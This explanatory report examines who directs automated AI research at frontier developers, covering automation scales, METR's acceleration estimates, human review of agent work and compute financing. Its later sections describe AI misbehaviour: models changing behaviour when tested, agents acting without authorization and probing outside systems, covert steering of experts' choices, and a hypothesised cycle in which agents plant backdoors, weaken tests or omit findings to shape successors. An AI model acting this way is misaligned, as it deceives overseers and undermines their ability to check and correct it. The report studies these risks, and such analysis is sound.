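# Who directs automated AI research when commercial competition drives its build-out

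## What is automated AI research, and what does it mean to direct it?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development (AI R&D) that human researchers did before. AI R&D covers whatever makes AI systems better, such as collecting data, inventing training procedures, writing code, running experiments and building tools. Automation is a matter of degree, ranging from a programmer asking a chatbot what an error message means to AI systems that would design, train and test their own successors with nobody involved. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D, because human and machine contributions mix too closely in practice to separate.

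The companies furthest along in automating AI research are the frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They compete with one another, and the data centres, chips and power they need cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Deciding what this infrastructure is used for involves several jobs, which different people or systems can do.

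### Where the idea comes from

In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote about the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The process of AI systems building successively better AI systems is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

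The idea later entered company policy. In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, a rulebook for judging dangerous capabilities, OpenAI warned of a model that improves itself and so becomes able to make further improvements, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the earlier target. By "intern" it means a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

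Experts disagree about whether any of this would lead to an explosion. Participants in the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards very high automation and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. More data may not settle the disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works. The outcome depends heavily on compute, the chips and computing time that training and experiments use. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, argued in Transformer's 2025 article that automating the research effort alone would not bring enormous gains. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, called limited compute the strongest objection to it, but replied that AI systems might find ways to get more out of the same chips.

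### How a new model comes about

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, largely by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well. A full-scale run is expensive, so researchers try most ideas on small models first. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. After the final training run, the developer tests the model for capabilities and dangers, often uses it inside the company, and then releases it.

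Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. They can now do parts of every stage, though they do some better than others. They write and debug experiment code, trace crashes, draw charts and summarise the results of safety tests. They also make training material. One employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself.

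There is less evidence that AI systems can generate research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts, but the systems were judging ideas somebody else had come up with. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. Two years later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes nearly the same distinction. It reports that Claude, the company's family of models, can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal.

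### Execution, review, direction-setting and authorization

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use "handoff" for the transfer of AI R&D from people to agents. They wrote it at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, and their account separates four functions:

- Execution is the work itself, such as writing research code, preparing data or scoring a model's attempts during training.
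- Review covers two checks: whether the work is any good, and whether the agents doing it have behaved harmfully along the way.
- Direction-setting means deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run.
- Authorization means approving steps that are costly or hard to undo, such as a large training run, a release, or a loosening of the watch on agents.

Suppose a model does well on short tasks but loses track during long ones. Someone suggests a new training method that rewards the model for each completed step as well as for finishing the task. The team has twenty other ideas and enough compute to test five. Direction-setting includes both choosing this idea and choosing how to test it, in this case by training two copies of a small model on the same data, one with the old method and one with the new.

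In the execution stage, a person or an agent writes the code, builds practice tasks, starts both runs, restarts the one that crashes overnight and plots the scores. The new method scores much higher, but a reviewer reads the model's attempts and finds that the gain is mostly an artefact, because the model has learned to split its work into trivial steps and collect a reward for each. The team then has another choice of direction to make, whether to drop the idea or repair it. It changes the reward so that only useful steps count, repeats the experiment and gets a smaller gain that survives review.

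Up to this point, a mistake would have wasted some days and a modest amount of compute. Using the method in the next full-scale training run risks more, so it needs authorization. Running the company's own agents on the resulting model and selling the model to the public also need authorization. Each approval follows another round of execution and review, this time of safety tests.

A person or an agent can perform any of these functions, and a company can hand over each one separately. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents now do most of the execution and AI monitors do most of the review, while people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

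The line between setting a direction and carrying it out is less clear than the definition suggests. Anthropic has described a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed hypotheses and designed every experiment. Anthropic concluded that the only meaningful human role was setting direction. But Pistillo and colleagues count choosing experiments as part of setting direction, and by that standard the agents were already doing a good part of it.

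Both descriptions make sense if direction has layers, which Anthropic illustrates with an engineering career. A junior employee hears that the export button is broken and fixes it. A more experienced one hears that the network slows down under heavy load and works out how to investigate. The most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Engineers make more of the decisions at each level, so the claim that "humans set the direction" means little unless the speaker specifies the layer.

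A weakness of authorization is that people who approve options prepared by others tend to ratify what they are given. Pistillo and colleagues take this point from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who wrote in 1997 about formal and real authority in organisations. In the invented case, a manager who signs off on the full-scale run after reading only an agent's summary has formal authority. How much real authority the manager still has depends on whether they could have spotted a bad proposal.

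### A scale from no AI to full autonomy

The most widely used scale for measuring how automated AI research is comes from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, modeled its approach on O*NET, a database economists use to look up the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. The paper splits a frontier developer's work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI systems automate it. Anthropic and others write the ratings as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

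The examples below all involve finding out why training runs have begun to crash. All are hypothetical except the one at AL4, which is based on a real incident at Anthropic. A routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours.

| Level | Role of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer reads the logs, finds the faulty setting and corrects it. |
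| AL1 | Marginal | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means, then works as before. |
| AL2 | Assists | The engineer runs the investigation; an AI tool writes a script to search the logs, and the engineer checks it. |
| AL3 | Collaborates | The engineer names the suspect settings; an agent tests each one and drafts a fix; the engineer decides what to try next and puts the pieces together. |
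| AL4 | Leads | The engineer hands over the incident with a few lines of explanation; the agent finds the cause, reproduces the crash and confirms a fix; the engineer supervises and approves. |
| AL5 | Autonomous | An agent notices the crashes, finds the cause and puts the repair into service with little or no human involvement. |

At AL4 the agent "leads" only the execution, since people still choose the problem, supply the request and approve the output. The step to AL5 is therefore larger than the numbering implies. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic uses AL5 for a system that would identify the problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, which covers all four functions. Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D work at AL4 in August 2026 and found none at AL5 in the work it measured.

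Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are quite subjective. Pistillo and colleagues point out a further problem with averages. If agents lead a quarter of the work, they may lead a quarter of every project or every task in one project out of four. The company-wide figure would be the same, but in the second case a whole line of research would already run with people only supervising.

### What "direction" can mean

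Direction-setting, as defined above, concerns questions and experiments, but in public argument about who directs AI research, "direct" has at least four meanings. A person can have a say in one of these senses and almost none in another.

Directing AI research includes choosing which questions researchers pursue. How a company divides its computing power shows these choices better than its mission statement does. Mint reported that in a sample week of July 2026, Anthropic gave about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D to safety work.

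Directing automated AI research also includes deciding how fast the work goes. A developer could study the same questions but run the experiments at half the rate. In 2026, about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered their statement in his newsletter.

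Direction can also mean setting safeguards by deciding which tests a model must pass, how closely people watch the agents, and which decisions no agent may make. Much of this is still undecided. Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, it has not yet specified which ones.

The last question is who benefits from the research, meaning who gets to use the results, who profits and who gains power over others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work that people can, must be democratically governed if it is to benefit all of humanity. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that a company needing far fewer researchers could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people.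 Good safeguards would not rule that out, because a careful, well-tested system can still benefit very few people.

These meanings conflict. Monitors that block agents' actions more readily would probably slow the work down, and faster work leaves less time for review. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that over one weekend in September, OpenAI published its account of how AI was speeding up its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for a voluntary slowdown across AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. A chief scientist presumably has as much say as anyone over which questions a company pursues, but Pachocki addressed the question of pace to the whole industry and to lawmakers.

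### Who might do the directing

Seven groups have some hold on the process, each by a different lever.

- Founders and boards have formal authority. They appoint, or are, the people who approve training runs and releases.
- Researchers pick many of the questions day to day, and they can leave. Their skills are scarce enough that Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million.
- Investors put up capital for the build-out, and can refuse the next round or attach terms to it.
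- Cloud and chip owners decide who gets compute, without which an idea stays untested.
- Customers reward some abilities more than others, which gives a developer reason to work on what sells.
- Governments can demand disclosure, set conditions or forbid. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would go further and give emergency powers over AI to the Secretary of Commerce and the Secretary of Homeland Security.
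- AI systems hold no office and own no shares. Their lever is the work: an agent that proposes the experiments and summarises the results shapes the options from which people choose.

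## How much do AI systems already decide, and could they come to set the direction?

Pistillo and colleagues say that AI companies are handing their research over to AI systems roughly in the order of execution, review and then decisions, most of which people still make. The companies publish many figures about execution, fewer about review and very few about decisions, so the question of who sets the direction is the hardest to answer from public evidence.

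### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI R&D Claude "leads", which corresponds to AL4 on the scale described earlier. The figure was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used Claude models to make the ratings. The index would be too high if those models overrate Claude's independence, and the trend would be distorted if their standards shifted between February and August.

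The index also depends heavily on the boundary between AL3 and work that counts as led by Claude. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. About two-thirds was at AL3, where agents do large chunks of the work and people make the decisions in between. If many of those tasks need only slightly more autonomy to cross that boundary, a modest improvement in the models could raise the index substantially.

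OpenAI instead reports effort, and in November 2026 its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) cites another OpenAI figure, a hundredfold increase within six months in the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff.

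Neither number measures how useful the work was. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. People contributed almost nothing to that project by volume, but a person who picks the problem and decides when to stop has a large influence on it.

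OpenAI's September claim to have built a "research intern" is about the quality of the work, but the company made that assessment itself. The claim is also about carrying out research rather than deciding what to research.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most extensive outside check on such claims is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, spent eleven weeks on the assessment. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

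METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task, such as a coding problem, has a clear goal and an answer that is easy to check. The estimate is uncertain, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

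Much of the public case rests on how fast one index has risen. Anthropic builds the index by combining its models' results on many benchmarks. METR found that it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

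The line can be read in other ways. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, as Lorica notes. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals for part of the period. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4, by a different method. He argues that bigger training runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, and one of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger run.

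In a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez says Ord's objection is fair but gives two reasons to believe METR anyway. First, METR repeated the analysis with different methods and sets of benchmarks and nearly always found something close to a doubling. Second, it relied more on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the public version. Accepting the second reason means trusting METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements.

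It is harder to establish how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR tentatively estimates about 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance. METR reached its estimate partly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, because the scores began to climb faster at around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

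The staff's own estimates are less useful. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

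Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said it had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data, and Anthropic later stated in a stock-market filing that it had crossed its own threshold.

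A team can double its pace while people still choose every question, so METR's estimate does not show who sets the direction. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

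One researcher described a subtler change, in which promising directions now turn up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". People still supply the ideas, but a team that can try all ten no longer has to judge beforehand which one is best. That judgement used to be a large part of setting a direction.

### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gets a much less dramatic picture from data on everyday use. OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at internal research tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind has released a similar chart. Naam found that agents still succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faults in the agents' tools.

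Projections from benchmark scores had suggested tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because testers time benchmark tasks by the hours a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the choice of tasks, since benchmarks need tasks that a machine can grade and real research is messier. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

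Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so he and METR are mostly describing different companies. Their findings are compatible in any case, because an assistant that fails one short task in five can still save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are quick to spot and it can try again.

Naam's figures are more relevant to whether an agent could run a research programme unattended. Ten 16-minute steps add up to less than three hours of work. If each step has an 80% chance of success, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, all ten succeed only about 11% of the time. Agents do better where they can notice and fix their own mistakes. This is much easier when code crashes than when the research question is badly chosen, because a bad question may still produce clean results for weeks.

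### Who checks the agents

People review less than 0.01% of agent activity, according to the summary of the handoff paper by Pistillo and colleagues, who derive the figure from the companies' own reports. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went to a human reviewer.

Anthropic does not publish the total number of agent sessions, so the paper estimates it. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People read about 50 of these, or at most one in a million (0.0001%), so "less than 0.01%" is a cautious figure.

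However, the summary's wording is broader than the evidence. The count covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It leaves out researchers who read an agent's output before using it and engineers who check code changes. The monitors had also already flagged the 50 transcripts as suspicious, so the sample is not random.

But 50 out of 100,000 means that people see only one flag in 2,000, and AI systems do most of the filtering and summarising that determines which one. Ordinary review may not catch what people miss this way. Anthropic has acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

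It would be tolerable for people to review only a tiny share of the agents' work if the monitors caught nearly everything. To check this, a company would have to plant faults in the work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

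### How misalignment could pass to a successor

Developers cannot yet rule out that their models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard tests also recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from one that Anthropic researchers had trained to be misaligned.

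When such a model works on its successor, it can influence the result by writing the training code, producing or filtering the data, and scoring the attempts that training reinforces. An agent that has learned to prioritise passing tests over doing the job properly may score a new model's attempts by the same standard, and so unintentionally reinforce that habit. An agent could also influence its successor deliberately, by tampering with the data or planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a certain signal.

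The company would normally hope to catch this in testing. But agents also generate test material and summarise the results, so the same agent could weaken a test or leave out a troubling finding. The company would then see a report with no problems in it and use the successor to help develop the next model. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it and is more capable than the last.

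The cycle is a hypothesis, and they cite no case of a model passing its aims to a successor. To succeed, an agent would need to have consistent aims, influence training enough to outweigh the other influences on it, and avoid the monitors through luck or skill. The hypothesis's individual elements are less speculative. In several incidents in 2026, agents at leading companies acted without authorization and tried to break into outside systems. Earlier that year, METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning agents running without the company's permission.

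An agent could influence the direction of research in this way without having authority over it. If companies also handed decisions to agents, a misaligned agent could steer research more directly, for instance by favouring model designs that are hard to monitor or approving safety experiments that waste time and compute.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI, thinks much of this alarm confuses two things. He says he speaks only for himself, but OpenAI would have a great deal to lose from a ban on the practice he defends.

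Ball calls it weak recursion when a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out its successor's development autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that the people who specified them were usually human researchers, working towards objectives that managers and executives had chosen. If he is right, METR has found good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

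He also points to spending. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but agents run on inference compute, the computing power a finished model uses when it runs, and every frontier developer has bought far more of it since METR's baseline period. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano likewise find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Spending and AI assistance overlap, though, because a company that pays for more inference can run more agents. The increase in spending is therefore weak evidence that AI was not responsible, but it does show that the loop depends on capital, which people still control.

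Evidence on current practice mostly supports Ball. Anthropic says that people set the goal in engineering work but no longer need to specify the method, and even work that Claude "leads" starts with a person's request.

His two categories are less useful for noticing a shift from one to the other. In the Anthropic project on supervising stronger models, people chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and agents decided the rest. If the next project starts from a vaguer request, agents will decide more. Each step looks like weak recursion because a person still gives the initial instruction. The comparison with iron is a poor guide here because iron has no part in choosing what the smith makes next.

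Ball and the handoff paper agree more than their tone suggests. Ball also thinks that letting AI control the development of its successors would be a bad idea, and he wants people to remain in charge "not just in name but in actual fact". They disagree about how likely heavy use of AI is to lead to a loss of control.

### Can people keep the authority and lose the direction?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. In their view, institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of the work and thinking, that dependence weakens. Each decision to replace a person makes sense to whoever makes it, and those who refuse fall behind those who do not. People may keep their votes, shares and job titles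 but have less and less influence through them.

The argument is about whole societies, and it depends on strong assumptions. AI would have to replace people almost everywhere, and people would have to fail to use their remaining power in time, even though they might have AI advisers to help defend their interests. An AI company is a smaller case and easier to examine, because AI would have to take over only one kind of work.

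Piper describes how that might look. The head of research still has the right to say no, but receives a new AI-written report on the next generation of models before finishing the last one. Although her scenario is a projection, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded part of it: "As the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret."

Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority makes the mechanism more exact. A manager and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The manager succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The manager chooses the project if she knows which is best, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal as long as their interests are close enough, because the alternative is to do nothing. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − *E*)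 × *e*.

Suppose an agent finds the best project 80% of the time. If the manager can find it independently 90% of the time, the agent makes the real decision in 8% of cases. If proposals arrive so fast that the manager can find it only 10% of the time, that share rises to 72%, even though the manager's formal powers are the same.

In theory, then, people can keep formal authority and lose real control over direction. The model also shows why they might let this happen. Deferring to a well-informed subordinate is sensible when both want the same thing, and companies routinely defer to expert staff. Deference becomes dangerous when their interests diverge, because a manager who cannot judge a proposal also cannot tell whether the subordinate's interests still match the company's.

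Some experimental evidence suggests that people defer to AI systems. In a trial that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran at Anthropic, experts made research decisions with the help of AI agents, each secretly instructed to favour one option. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the participants chose that option 86% of the time. They do not say how often people would have chosen it unaided, so the figure does not measure how much the agents influenced the choices. It does suggest that participants seldom resisted the covert steering effectively.

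A company can raise *E* again by having people repeat an important experiment, asking a different model for a second opinion, or limiting the number of proposals that one person has to judge. A second model may share the first one's blind spots, and the other remedies take time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies mix deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and report how many the responsible people reject, because a manager who approves nearly all of the flawed ones is directing the research in name only.

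## Who pays for the build-out and owns the machines?

A research manager who can tell good proposals from bad ones still needs chips to test them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from larger companies, using money from customers and investors. Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow because it had to publish a prospectus before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

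### From customers to power plants

Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue alone at almost $17 billion.

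Investors have put in far more than Anthropic has so far needed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised before the listing and $131 billion still on hand. The November share sale raised another $81.3 billion for Anthropic and for shareholders who were selling. Six business partners (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26 billion of shares privately. All six make chips or rent them out.

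Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that it cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, nearly half of revenue. Most of this money goes to cloud companies, which use it to buy chips and build data centres. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the 2026 AI spending of the "hyperscalers" at nearly $700 billion. The term usually means Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. Some of this spending pays for leases and power contracts, so not all of it adds computing power this year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that total capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

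Nvidia receives a large part of this spending. Its AI sales jumped in 2023 and have since grown by about 70% a year. In its annual report, Nvidia says that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies this company as very likely OpenAI, which can be one of the largest sources of demand for chips without buying any itself. Most of the world's capacity to manufacture advanced chips is in Taiwan, primarily at TSMC.

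Electricity is another cost of the build-out. The Financial Times reported a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators in connection with Anthropic, though Reuters could not verify it, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Ordinary electricity customers may end up paying for some of the new power lines and plants. Anthropic has promised to cover the full cost of grid upgrades for its data centres, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that the company is still working out how to handle capacity it leases in existing data centres.

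Some of the money Amazon invests in Anthropic returns to Amazon as cloud revenue. In April 2026 Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon also resells Claude to its cloud customers, and analysts at SemiAnalysis (2026) credit those sales with raising the cloud division's profit margins. Because Amazon supplied part of the money, its rising cloud sales are weaker evidence of demand for AI than they appear, and the 12,000 large customers are better evidence.

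### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. These companies rent much of their capacity to others, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses the compute.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each frontier developer uses, measured in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

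| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025, in millions of H100s (90% range) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX |

The five developers' totals add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million by then, and perhaps 16 million were running, which would give the five 38% of running capacity. If installation takes longer than Epoch AI assumes, fewer chips were running and the share could be about half. The rest serves smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and older businesses such as ad targeting.

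These figures are already out of date. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic has since rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI had built for its own models. It has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot expand their compute faster than everyone else for long. If the two had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the industry could make chips and build data centres.

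### Agents and customers want the same chips

A developer uses compute to serve customers, train the models it will release, and run the many smaller experiments that come before them. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not publish the full split. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the accounts that, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went on paying customers and about 7% on free users, leaving at least 66% for training, research and Claude's use inside the company.

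A year earlier, paying customers had accounted for up to 44%. Their share fell while revenue rose 14-fold, partly because Anthropic became much more efficient at serving them and partly because it had too few chips to meet demand.

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Research had a larger share in 2024, and most of the research compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. Neither company says how much compute it uses to run research agents.

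Those agents run on inference compute, just as customers' requests do, and the experiments they start need more chips. The agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem used capacity that could otherwise have gone to customers or to other research.

That choice is expensive when chips are scarce. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has. It spent $2.38 billion serving them in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.29 billion, or almost $7 for every dollar. This is an average, and the next customer would probably bring in less. Still, a manager who assigns a rack of chips to research agents may be giving up several times what the chips cost to run. Anthropic nevertheless put about two-thirds of its compute into research and internal use, so its managers must expect future models to be worth more than the sales they are turning away.

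When Amazon or Microsoft runs a developer's model for its own cloud customers, the developer may be unable to redirect that computing capacity to research. Epoch AI estimates that such arrangements accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

### What suppliers can control

A supplier that delivers late makes a research programme smaller. Suppose again that a team has twenty ideas and enough compute to test five. If half its chips fail to arrive, it can test only two or three, but it still picks which ones. The shortage affects the choice indirectly, because the team is likely to drop ideas that need large experiments first. To choose the questions itself, a supplier would have to supply chips only for particular experiments or have a say in how the team ranks its ideas.

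The contract terms that Tom's Hardware lists from the prospectus cover amounts, dates, hardware and exit rights. They give suppliers some power to limit Anthropic but no control over which experiments it runs. They also restrain the suppliers, as neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel the equipment leases between them unless the other defaults.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX offers less protection. Either side may end it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Later versions guarantee an initial period that ends in early 2027. By then Anthropic expects to be paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, twice its average monthly bill for all compute in the first half of 2026. SpaceX, a competitor, will then be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity within three months, though it would lose about $37 billion a year in rent.

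Shares give suppliers less control than the value of their stakes suggests. Amazon and Google each own Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the November offering price. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries no votes except where the law requires them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon's early investment of $8.0 billion is also converting into non-voting shares. The founders control most of the ordinary votes. Amazon's stake probably makes it less likely to stop supplying Anthropic, because that would damage its own investment.

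Microsoft is both a major shareholder in OpenAI and one of its main suppliers of computing power. It used to give OpenAI 20% of the revenue from OpenAI models that it hosted for its own customers, but has paid it none of that revenue since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. OpenAI now also rents computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, so a refusal by Microsoft to supply it would do less damage than before.

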